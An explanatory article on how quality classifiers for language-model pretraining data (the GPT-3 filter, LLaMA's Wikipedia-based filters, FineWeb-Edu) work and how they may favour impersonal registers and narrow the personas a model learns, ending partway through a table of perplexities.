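# How quality filters for pretraining data select register and persona

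## Quality filtering, register and persona

In quality filtering, the developers of a large language model decide which of the documents they have collected are good enough to train on. Many leave much of that decision to a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each document by how closely it resembles writing they have chosen as good, called the reference text. OpenAI's reference text for GPT-3, in 2020, included Wikipedia and books. FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, consists of web pages that a classifier rated as educational.

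A classifier that learns to score reference texts such as encyclopedia articles highly may learn to reward their style as well as their subjects. Encyclopedia articles seldom use the word "I" and almost never ask the reader a question, so the classifier may also favor text by people who write that way. Whether this affects how a finished chatbot talks without instructions about style is a separate and harder question.

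### Pretraining on web text

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers cut documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token in view of the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model so as to lower its loss, which for a document of T tokens is

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. It doesn't distinguish facts from tone, so the model learns both in the same way, because both help it predict the next token. If most passages about burns in the training data are impersonal, an impersonal continuation is the better guess when the preceding words don't settle the tone.

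This first and longest stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and feedback. Pretraining supplies the vast majority of the data a model ever sees (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*), but the model usually acquires the assistant's identity and values only in post-training.

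Most open pretraining data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts that month's crawl at 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, so about two thirds of the crawl revisits pages captured in earlier crawls. The extracted plain text takes up about 7% of the space of the full captures (both compressed), since most of a web page is code and layout.

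Even after extraction, much of the text is boilerplate, such as menus and notices repeated across pages, and some is error messages or filler written to attract search engines. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an earlier corpus, the Pile, was being made, its most common 13-token sequences were repeated characters, such as a row of dashes that appeared 11 million times. A model trained on raw web text would spend part of its training learning to predict such sequences.

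### Where the quality classifier sits

Developers therefore run the pages through a series of filters, usually with those that need the least compute early. The order varies between corpora, and some developers skip a step, but a typical pipeline begins by identifying the language. A fast classifier uses short sequences of characters to estimate the probability that a page is in English. Google's C4 corpus required a probability of 0.99, while the later RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora set the threshold at 0.65 and 0.5. Language detectors are less accurate at recognizing minority dialects such as African-American Vernacular English, as Albalak and colleagues note, so a strict threshold can discard such writing before any filter assesses its quality.

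Hand-written rules look only at counts and surface marks, but they too can affect register. C4's filters removed pages with fewer than five sentences and deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark. People who type quickly in a forum often leave off the final full stop, so the punctuation rule deletes those lines. DeepMind's MassiveText excluded documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and those in which a single repeated line made up more than 30% of the text.

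The quality classifier usually runs on the documents that remain after rule-based filtering. Like any selection method in the survey's scheme, it combines a function that scores each document with a rule that turns the score into a decision. The score might be the estimated probability that a page comes from Wikipedia. The rule might keep every page above 0.9, or it might keep pages at random with odds that rise with the score. The retention rate, which is the share of documents kept, depends on both the function and the rule. Because the classifier has to process billions of pages, it must use little compute per page, and many developers have used simple models based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

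Developers decide what counts as quality. Albalak and colleagues concede that the term has no settled definition for pretraining data, and they use it to mean text that people are known to have written and have probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. The list is reasonable but skews toward one register, since everything on it except books is impersonal exposition.

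Deduplication removes repeated pages, either before or after the quality classifier runs, depending on the pipeline. Exact copies are easy to find. A common method for finding near copies, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, reduces these to a compact fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. For MassiveText, the threshold for treating two documents as duplicates was an estimated overlap of 0.8. Removing copies saves training time and makes the model less likely to memorise passages verbatim.

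### One fact in three registers

The NHS's *Burns and scalds* page, from Britain's public health service, gives simple advice: hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, as soon as possible and within three hours of the injury. Here is that advice in three invented versions. An encyclopedia entry might put it this way:

> First aid for a burn consists of holding the injured area under cool running water for 20 minutes. Cooling should begin as soon as possible, and no later than three hours after the injury.

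On a forum, someone answers a person who has just posted about a burn:

> Ouch! Get it under the tap right now, cool running water, 20 mins. When did you do it? Under 3 hours ago and it's probably still worth doing, but sooner is better.

And a blogger tells a story:

> Last Sunday I caught my wrist on the oven door while fussing over the potatoes. My sister, who is a good deal calmer than I am, marched me to the sink and told me to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. It felt absurdly long, but she was right. You want to start cooling a burn as soon as you can, and certainly within three hours.

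| | Encyclopedia entry | Forum reply | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 34 | 32 | 75 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| "You" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Questions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct commands | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Words that soften a claim | 0 | 1 ("probably") | 0 |
| Words that strengthen a claim | 0 | 0 | 1 ("certainly") |

A reader with a burnt hand would do the same thing after reading any of the three. The forum reply never mentions a burn because the post above it already has, so the reply is hard to follow outside its thread. More than half of the blog post has no medical use.

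These versions differ in what linguists call register. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. They describe a register by setting out the situation, finding the linguistic features that are common in it, and explaining how those features serve it. In this account, the language follows from the situation. The forum writer is addressing one person who was injured minutes ago, so a question and a command are useful. The encyclopedia writer is addressing anybody, at any time, and has no use for "you" or "I".

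Hardly any register has words entirely its own, so registers differ mainly in how often they use certain kinds of words, measured across many texts. Conversation, for example, has more pronouns and fewer nouns than news reports. A quality filter that classifies text by its words and word pairs therefore has, in principle, enough information to tell registers apart, even if it was built to detect something else.

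Register overlaps with several other things that a filter might respond to, of which topic is the most troublesome. The three burn texts show that register can vary within a single topic. But Biber, Conrad and Reppen (1998), in *Register variation and English for Specific Purposes*, count topic as one part of the situation, along with purpose, setting and interactiveness. Topic and register are also correlated on the web. For example, there are more forum threads about broken phones than about medieval coinage. A filter that only preferred some topics would therefore also change the mix of registers.

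A dialect is the variety of a language used by a group of speakers, such as the people of a region or a social class. A Glaswegian and a Texan answering the same forum post write in the same register but different dialects. In practice, register and dialect also overlap, because edited registers tend to require the standard dialect. A filter that favors encyclopedia prose is therefore likely to penalize writers who use other dialects.

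Individual style is the variation in language that the situation doesn't explain. Biber and Conrad tie it to the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. The blogger's choice of "fusses" over potatoes, where another blogger would write "cooks", is a matter of style.

Machine-learning researchers more often sort pages by format, the kind of page a text appears as, such as an article, a forum thread or a product page. Format is a rougher label than register, since the same blog may carry both recipes and sermons. Recently, some machine-learning researchers have begun to use register too. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) labels pretraining documents with nine main web registers and 25 finer ones, and allows a page to belong to several registers or to none. Under this scheme, the encyclopedia entry would probably count as informational description, the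 forum reply as interactive discussion and the blog post as narrative.

### Stance and persona

Some features in the table show how committed a writer is to a claim and how the writer treats the reader. *Styles of stance in English* (Biber and Finegan, 1989) defines stance as the "lexical and grammatical expression of attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment" about what a text asserts. The paper counts twelve kinds of stance marker, including adverbs of certainty, verbs of doubt, and modals of necessity such as "should". Even the encyclopedia entry has one of these markers.

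Hyland's *Stance and engagement* (2005), a study of 240 research articles, sorts such devices by their use. Hedges ("might", "perhaps") hold back full commitment to a claim, while boosters ("clearly", "obviously") press it. Attitude markers express the writer's feelings, and self-mention makes the writer's presence explicit. Hyland classes questions, commands and the pronoun "you" separately as engagement, because they draw in the reader, but stance in the broad sense includes both groups. Hyland also counts stepping back and hiding one's involvement as taking a stance, so an impersonal tone is a choice too.

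Stance in this sense is separate from political opinion. "A carbon tax would clearly fail" and "a carbon tax would clearly work" express opposite opinions with the same stance. Replacing "would clearly" with "might" in either sentence changes its stance but not the side it leans toward. The burn texts have three stances and express no political opinion. A filter could change how confident a model's text sounds without changing the opinions it expresses, or the reverse.

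Minder and colleagues describe persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A speaker with one persona can still sound different in different situations. The same person may write a formal encyclopedia entry and, an hour later, a casual forum reply, because persona and situation together predict what a person will write.

Registers differ, however, in how much they reveal about the writer's persona. The blog post shows a flustered cook who trusts her sister and can laugh at herself, whereas almost anyone could have written the encyclopedia entry. This gives some reason to suspect that a filter that reduces the amount of personal writing also narrows the range of personas a model can learn. The suspicion depends on a further hypothesis that Minder and colleagues explain and build on. Under this hypothesis, pretraining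 teaches a model to simulate the many personas in its data, because knowing who is speaking makes text easier to predict, and post-training then assembles the assistant's persona from fragments of them.

### From reference text to assistant

If filtering does shape how an assistant talks, the influence has to pass along a chain:

reference text → classifier score → surviving corpus → base model → assistant

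Each link needs its own evidence. To show that the reference text's manner affects its score, a researcher would have to hold the information constant, for example by comparing a classifier's scores for the three burn texts. A difference in scores may not change the corpus much, because the effect also depends on the threshold and on how many pages of each kind reached the classifier. The relevant measure of this effect is the share of each register's pages that the filter keeps.

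Training experiments can test whether the filtered corpus changes the base model by comparing two models that differ only in how developers filtered their data. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a base model tends to match the style of its prompt, and one that has seen comparatively few blogs may still have seen millions of them, enough to continue "Last Sunday I" in the right voice. The effect, if there is one, should be easiest to find in the model's default tone, the register and stance it adopts when the prompt does not call for any.

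Post-training is another possible explanation for an assistant's tone, because it shapes tone directly. If the example answers are courteous, hedged and impersonal, the assistant may learn to write that way whatever its pretraining data looked like. Comparing finished assistants from two companies cannot separate the effects of filtering and post-training, because both will differ. Researchers would need to give identical post-training to base models trained on differently filtered data, then compare how the resulting assistants answer the same question, such as how to treat a burn.

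## How a reference-text classifier works: the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI's GPT-3 filter has a simple design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it in one paragraph of an appendix, which includes the rule for keeping a document, written as a line of code. Other developers took up the approach. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how data filters treat different kinds of website, lists similar classifiers in the pipelines of the Pile and Google's PaLM.

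OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, covering 2016 to 2019, and ended with 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. It discarded 98.7% of the crawl by volume. Deduplication explains only a small part of the reduction, since it shrank the data by about 10% on average.

### From page to score

Brown and colleagues trained the classifier on positive examples from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books found on the web, and on negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. WebText, which OpenAI treated as the main stand-in for high quality, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

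Each document's label records only which collection it came from. Nobody read the documents to judge their quality, and the negative class must include many good pages along with the junk. The classifier therefore estimates where a page came from, and OpenAI used that estimate as a measure of quality.

The classifier works on word counts. A program splits each page at the white space and uses a hash function to assign each word to a numbered slot in a long table. The same word always goes to the same slot, and the program counts how many words land in each. With hashing, the developers don't have to compile a vocabulary, but two unrelated words occasionally share a slot.

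This step discards word order, so shuffling the words of the encyclopedia entry on burns would leave its score exactly the same. Changing "20 minutes" to "2 minutes" would make the advice wrong, but it would alter only two of the counts, so the score would probably hardly change.

Logistic regression then turns the counts into a score s between 0 and 1:

log(s / (1 − s)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

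Here x₁ is the count in the first slot, w₁ is that slot's weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that reference documents score close to 1 and crawl documents close to 0. s / (1 − s) is the odds that the document comes from the reference text, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The weights add to the logarithm of the odds, so each occurrence of a word multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

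This is crude, but it separates the two collections well. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) built a replica to score school newspapers, and it classified 91.7% of its held-out test set correctly.

### From score to decision

Brown and colleagues made the decision partly random instead of using a fixed cutoff. For each document, their program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α = 9 and keeps the document if the number is larger than 1 − s.

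In a Pareto distribution, most draws are small and a few are large. The textbook version starts at 1, and with that version every draw would exceed 1 − s and the filter would keep the entire crawl. But OpenAI's code calls a function from NumPy, a numerical library for the Python programming language, and the library's documentation explains that this function draws from a shifted version that starts at zero. The chance that such a draw exceeds a number x is (1 + x)^−α. Substituting 1 − s for x and 9 for α gives the retention rate for documents with a given score:

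retention rate = (2 − s)^−9

A document with a score of 0.99 therefore has a 91% chance of being kept. The chance falls to 42% at 0.9 and to 2.6% at 0.5, where a page is as likely to come from the reference text as from the crawl. At 0, it is 0.2%, or one in 512.

Even the lowest-scoring page has a small chance of being kept, because Brown and colleagues wanted some documents that were unlike the reference text and used a random draw to include them. These pages can add up when most of the crawl scores low. In a hypothetical crawl of 100,000 pages, where 1,000 score 0.99 and the other 99,000 score 0, the rule would keep about 914 of the high-scoring pages and 193 of the others, so roughly one in six of the kept pages would have scored 0. The rule therefore makes a register that the classifier scores low much rarer but doesn't remove it entirely.

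"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" sets α = 9 to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText, and reports that the reweighting lowered the model's loss on a range of text samples from outside the training distribution.

*The Pile* (2021) reports that the same rule, with a different classifier, kept 59% of documents at α = 1, 24% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. These averages fit the formula. At α = 1, for instance, a page with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of being kept, so the overall rate must be above 50%. *The Pile* settled on α = 3, which gave the amount of text needed.

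OpenAI also trained GPT-3 directly on the reference text. Only 60% of the training examples came from the filtered crawl. Another 3% came from Wikipedia, and the rest came from an enlarged WebText and two collections of books. OpenAI sampled some of these sources far more heavily than others relative to their size, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered crawl. If GPT-3's default tone resembled its reference text, the filter would be only one possible reason.

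### Why the manner of writing moves the score

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, a study from Apple, start from what an ideal classifier would do. Given equal numbers of reference and crawl documents to train on, its score for a document x would be

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of x under the reference text and p_crawl(x) is its probability under the crawl. If three out of four documents like x in the training sample come from the reference text, the best estimate is 0.75. Rearranging gives the odds:

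s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x)

An ideal classifier therefore ranks documents by how much more probable they are under the reference text than under the crawl. (Unequal numbers of examples would multiply all the odds by the same constant, which would not change the ranking.) The formula has no term for quality. Any feature more common in one collection than in the other changes the score, whether it concerns accuracy, subject or tone.

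Suppose the word "I" occurs in 20% of reference documents and 50% of crawl documents and, for simplicity, that it occurs independently of everything else on the page. Then an "I" multiplies the odds that the page is a reference document by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the rest of the page gives a score of 0.5, or even odds, the "I" lowers the odds to 0.4 and the score to 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29. The retention rate drops from 2.6% to 0.8%.

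| Score from the rest of the page | Retention rate | Score after counting "I" | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.98 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 0.78 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.29 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% |

The word "I" barely reduces the chance that the filter keeps a page that otherwise looks just like the reference text. It matters more for borderline pages, because the retention curve is steep there. The absence of "I" also raises a page's score, multiplying the odds by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Starting from even odds, a page without "I" would score 0.62 and survive 5.3% of the time, nearly seven times as often as an otherwise identical page with the word.

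Words do not occur independently. Pages that contain "I" usually also contain "my" and "me", so multiplying the odds by 0.4 for each of them would count nearly the same evidence three times. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, which removes much of this overcounting.

The bigger uncertainty is the direction of the effect. GPT-3's reference text included books, many of which are full of dialogue and first-person narration, while a raw crawl contains many shop and directory pages that never use "I". The real filter could therefore have given "I" a positive weight. A classifier with only Wikipedia as its reference text would be easier to predict. The derivation shows that manner can affect the score, but the size of the effect in a particular classifier has to be measured. For example, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) raised a classifier's score by rephrasing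 text in the style of Wikipedia.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that their own classifier used an irrelevant feature, document length. Its reference text was OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by OpenAI's GPT models. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores. The bias persisted when the researchers changed the mix of lengths in the reference text. It disappeared only when they picked crawl examples that were as short as the reference documents, so length no longer distinguished the two collections. A classifier that used scientific papers and blogs as its reference text had no such bias, which is consistent with the bias coming from the contrast between the particular collections being compared.

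### Whether the filtered text resembles the reference text

Developers often justify these filters by saying that they would train on the reference text if there were enough of it, and that the classifier finds more text of the same kind. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this idea on models of 350 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each model trained on about 8 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. The researchers ranked pages by score and kept the top fraction, with no random draw. They kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. Their classifier used logistic regression, as OpenAI's did, but its input was a list of 384 numbers that a small neural network computed from each document.

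They compared several reference texts by measuring the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school multiple-choice questions, and their loss on the reference text, which should fall if filtering makes the training data more like that text.

| Reference text | Contents | ARC-Easy accuracy as the filter tightens | Loss on the reference text as the filter tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | Answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Generally rises | Falls, then rises |
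| OpenHermes and ELI5 | GPT-4 answers; explanations from Reddit | Generally rises | Falls, then rises |
| KnowledgePile | Scientific papers and blogs | Generally rises | Falls, then rises |
| OpenWebMath | Mathematical web pages | Rises, then dips | Falls, then rises |
| ARC-Easy | The test's own kind of question | Rises, to the highest level of all | Falls throughout |

Stricter filtering usually produced a model that answered more questions correctly, but past a certain point it also made the model worse at predicting the reference text the filter was meant to imitate. When the reference text was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

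To interpret the loss, the researchers split it into two parts. For a model that had learned the distribution of its training data perfectly,

loss on the reference text = H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered)

The first term, the entropy of the reference text, does not depend on how strict the filter is. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting the reference text with the probabilities of the filtered corpus. It is zero only when the two distributions match, so a rising loss would mean that the filtered corpus is moving away from the reference text. But a small model trained on 8 billion tokens learns its data far from perfectly, so its loss is only a rough guide to the divergence.

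Their explanation follows from the ratio. A document typical of the reference text can still get a modest score if it is also typical of the crawl. Suppose biographies make up 10% of the reference text and 5% of the crawl, while articles on plant taxonomy make up 1% of the reference text and 0.1% of the crawl. The ratio is 2 for biographies and 10 for plant taxonomy. If the filter keeps only the top 0.1% of the crawl, and no other kind of page has a higher ratio, the filtered corpus will contain only plant taxonomy, even though biographies are ten times as common in the reference text. Nait Saada and colleagues call this an implicit filtering of the reference text, because the classifier in effect selects crawl pages that resemble only the part of the reference text least like ordinary web pages.

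To check this explanation, they divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by their classifier's scores. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring groups and rose sharply on the bottom ones. The average over all ten groups gives the fall and rise in the table. In a separate test, they further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on KnowledgePile. Training on the top-scoring tenth improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but the same amount of training on the whole collection didn't. The top-scoring documents were evidently closer to the benchmark's questions, which would explain how a model can get better at the benchmark while getting worse at predicting the reference text.

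Unlike the classifier, importance sampling aims to match the reference text, picking crawl documents so that the selection has the same proportions. With OpenOrca as the target, it gave lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse accuracy on ARC-Easy. It beat the classifier on ARC-Easy only when the benchmark's own questions were the target. Matching the reference text is therefore a different goal from improving the model's test results, and a strict classifier is better at improving test results.

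*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the 2026 version of the study, emphasizes a further comparison, from which it concludes that filtered data can be better than the high-quality data it imitates. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl, which gave them a new reference text with more than enough tokens to train on. A model trained directly on this text reached 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used the same text as the reference for a new classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of what that classifier scored reached 53.8%. But the "high-quality data" was itself a fifth of a web crawl, so the result may mostly reflect the benefit of filtering a crawl more strictly. It doesn't show that filtered web pages beat Wikipedia or any other text that people have edited.

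Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the scores measure quality at all. They proposed a property called data-conditioning. One dataset is better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This would be impossible if training were perfect, but a model with limited training can learn more about garbled text from clean text than from the garbled text itself.

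To check that the property exists, the researchers scrambled token order in a varying share of documents. Models trained on less scrambled data mostly did better on more scrambled data too, except for data with no scrambling. When the researchers grouped pages by classifier score, with OpenOrca as the reference text, they found no such order. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those groups themselves, possibly because the middle of the range is more varied.

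How much this failure matters depends on whether one accepts the definition. A collection of excellent poems would be poor preparation for predicting spam, but the poems would still be good. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the classifier's score ranks text from dirty to clean the way the scrambling scale does. The researchers think the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject, as the probability ratio would suggest.

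The study didn't use Wikipedia as a reference text, so it doesn't directly test the claim that a filter makes a corpus resemble Wikipedia, but it suggests that the claim depends on how strict the filter is. Mild filtering lowered the loss on every reference text, so it probably made the corpus more like the text the filter was imitating. Strict filtering overshot, collecting pages rich in whatever set the reference text apart from the ordinary web. If the same happens when Wikipedia is the reference text, and if an impersonal manner is part of what sets Wikipedia apart, a strict filter could produce a corpus more impersonal than Wikipedia itself. The loss curves can't show whether this happens, because they don't separate manner from subject.

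OpenAI's random rule would reduce the distortion without removing it. To reproduce the proportions of the reference text, a filter would have to keep documents at rates proportional to p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x). That ratio is 99 times as high for a score of 0.99 as for a score of 0.5, but the GPT-3 rule keeps a page scoring 0.99 only 35 times as often as one scoring 0.5. Above 0.99, the retention rate can barely rise, however typical of the reference text a page is.

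### An earlier warning about strict filters

Researchers saw signs of trouble with strict filtering well before the Apple study. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used OpenAI's random rule with a simple classifier that distinguished OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, from unfiltered Common Crawl. Gao varied α from 1 to 8, producing filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Each filter ran until it had collected 40 gigabytes of text, so the training sets differed in how strictly they were filtered, but not in size. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

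Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose with mild filtering, then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data was not the best one. The point at which accuracy began to fall varied by task, and several tasks showed no clear trend, some because the models did little better than guessing.

Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Resemblance to OpenWebText2 may correlate with quality among typical pages, but among the few highest-scoring pages, more of the score comes from superficial features.

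If that is right, strict filters should throw out good writing of other kinds. To test this, Gao trained more classifiers to recognize text like BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and text like abstracts from the medical database PubMed. The share of book-like text held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text like medical abstracts started to drop earlier. Neither kind of writing is low-quality by ordinary standards, but Reddit users seldom link to either. The added classifiers were as shallow as the filter, so the exact shares are not very reliable, but the decline is what the ratio predicts for registers that are less common in the reference text than in the crawl.

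In the Apple study by Nait Saada and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy mostly kept rising as the filter tightened. Both results can hold, because a strict filter can help with one kind of test and hurt with others. That study reports its main results for a single benchmark, and the selected pages became more like it as the filter tightened. Gao's 13 tasks drew on a wider range of text. Gao also warns against expecting the thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or datasets.

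### Pages that Wikipedia cites

Changing the reference text changes the filter, even when the classifier stays equally simple. In *LLaMA* (2023), Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta trained a linear classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly sampled pages. They discarded every page that the classifier didn't assign to the first group, rather than keeping some low-scoring pages at random. *DataComp-LM* (2024) later compared an approximation of GPT-3's reference mix with other choices.

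The positive examples for LLaMA's filter are pages that Wikipedia cites, which are usually not written like encyclopedia entries, although Nait Saada and colleagues describe the filter as using Wikipedia as its standard. A cited page may be a newspaper report, a journal article or a government notice. News reports quote people, and journal articles often say "we". Wikipedia's sourcing rules discourage editors from citing personal blogs and forum threads, so the positive examples would contain few of them. The classifier would therefore probably give the forum reply and the blog post about burns low scores, however sound their advice. That preference would come from Wikipedia editors' decision about which sources to trust, which they made for purposes unrelated to language models.

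Wikipedia's own prose also affected LLaMA's data selection at an earlier step. Before applying the classifier, Meta ran the crawl through a pipeline called CCNet, which, as *Dolma* (2024) explains, measures similarity to Wikipedia by perplexity. A simple language model trained on short sequences of words from Wikipedia predicts the text of each page, and perplexity is the exponential of its average loss per token. A page full of phrases that are rare in Wikipedia gets a high perplexity, which CCNet treats as a sign of low quality. Pages in the main English part of LLaMA's crawl data, which made up 67% of the training mix, therefore had to pass both this filter and the classifier, which was based on what Wikipedia cites.

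Another 15% of Meta's mix came from C4, a corpus that Google filtered mostly with hand-written rules about punctuation and length. Touvron and colleagues included it because they had found in early experiments that using differently processed versions of Common Crawl improved performance. A chatty blog post that failed both Wikipedia-based filters could still reach the model through C4 if it passed those rules.

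## FineWeb-Edu and DCLM: educational value and written answers as the standard

Two open corpora released in 2024 use quality standards quite different from Wikipedia. FineWeb-Edu contains pages that a classifier predicts a language model would grade as useful for teaching schoolchildren. DCLM-Baseline contains pages that resemble answers to questions, and a language model wrote many of the example answers used to train its classifier. Many others have since reused these classifiers or trained similar ones.

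### Grading pages for school use

FineWeb-Edu is the educational subset of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. FineWeb's developers had already cleaned the corpus with language detection, hand-written rules and deduplication. To select the educational pages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) took 460,000 random pages from one snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, grade each page's educational value from 0 to 5. Running such a large model on the whole corpus would have been very expensive, so they trained a much smaller one to predict its grades.

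The prompt lists five criteria, each worth one point. Llama adds up the points, justifies the total in at most 100 words and gives the score. Penedo and colleagues found that this additive scale worked better than asking for a single overall rating. They also had the model focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

| Point | Content | Presentation | Imagined reader |
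|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, possibly among advertisements | No requirement | None |
| 2 | Some educational material, possibly superficial or mixed with other things | May be disorganized or incoherent | None |
| 3 | Key concepts relevant to school curricula | Coherent, perhaps like a textbook introduction or basic tutorial | A learner, but some concepts may be too hard for grade school |
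| 4 | Substantial and focused, perhaps with exercises and solutions | Clear, consistent style, perhaps like a textbook chapter | A child in grade school at most |
| 5 | Detailed reasoning and thorough insight, with nothing non-educational | Easy to follow | A child in primary or grade school |

A page can get two points even if it is badly written. The third point, which a page needs to get into FineWeb-Edu, is the first to require coherence. A clear and consistent style matters only for the fourth and fifth points. But the prompt gives Llama all five criteria before it grades a page, and two of them compare a good page to a textbook or tutorial, so Llama may give the third point more readily to pages that look like one.

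The threshold of 3 also affects how difficult the retained pages can be. A page can earn the third point with concepts too complex for grade school, but not the fourth or fifth. A good university-level explanation could therefore pass with exactly three points. Hugging Face writes in its online report on the corpus that this threshold let it retain some advanced educational pages.

None of the criteria concerns accuracy. A clear, well-organized lesson that told children to put butter on a burn could earn all five points, unless Llama penalized the error even though the criteria don't call for it. The criteria don't mention formality, humor or the word "I" either, but they do penalize material that isn't educational. In the blog post about the burnt wrist, that material would be the potatoes and the calm sister, the same details that reveal the writer's persona. A grader could therefore give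 personal writing a lower score without judging its style.

### From Llama's grades to a corpus

The smaller model has two parts. An existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, converts each page into a list of numbers, e₁ to eₙ, that represents its meaning and probably some of its style. Linear regression then predicts the grade:

predicted grade = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Penedo and colleagues fitted b and the weights on 410,000 of Llama's grades and left the embedding model unchanged. They rounded each prediction to a whole number, so a page can pass with a raw prediction of only about 2.5. Unlike the GPT-3 filter, this classifier has no fixed weight for each word, so it is harder to tell which features of a page raise its score.

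On the other 50,000 graded pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher with the share of all such pages that the classifier selected. The score therefore measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, not whether Llama can recognize good teaching material. Hugging Face also tried two Mixtral models and a panel of all three models as graders, but judged Llama alone to be the most reliable.

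Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The filter removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

### What the educational filter gained and lost

To test the filter, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46% to 57%. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives about 25%, so accuracy there rose from about 8 points above chance to about 12.

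*MiniCPM4* (2025), a technical report on small models for phones and similar devices, supports these results with a separate comparison that used 1.2-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 100 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 59.2% | 70.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25.2% | 34.6% |
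| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HellaSwag | What probably happens next | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 73.3% | 72.1% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 39.0% | 38.1% |
| CommonSenseQA | General common sense | 34.3% | 31.5% |

The gains on school science questions are large. The losses elsewhere are small, and some may be noise, but they are all on questions about everyday life, where a corpus of educational text would probably help least.

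Stricter thresholds made this trade-off worse. Hugging Face reports that thresholds above 3 further improved performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly reduced it on HellaSwag and PIQA. Those models trained on only 8 billion tokens from a single snapshot, so the result may not hold for the whole corpus. Even at a threshold of 3, HellaSwag scores fell slightly in the longer run on 350 billion tokens. A threshold of 2 also did well, and Hugging Face separately released that version, which has 5.4 trillion tokens. That is about 36% of FineWeb, compared with about 9% at a threshold of 3.

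Penedo and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted different kinds of text. These are some of the perplexities they report (lower is better):

| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
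| Tweets, white subset | 98.5 | 192.4 |
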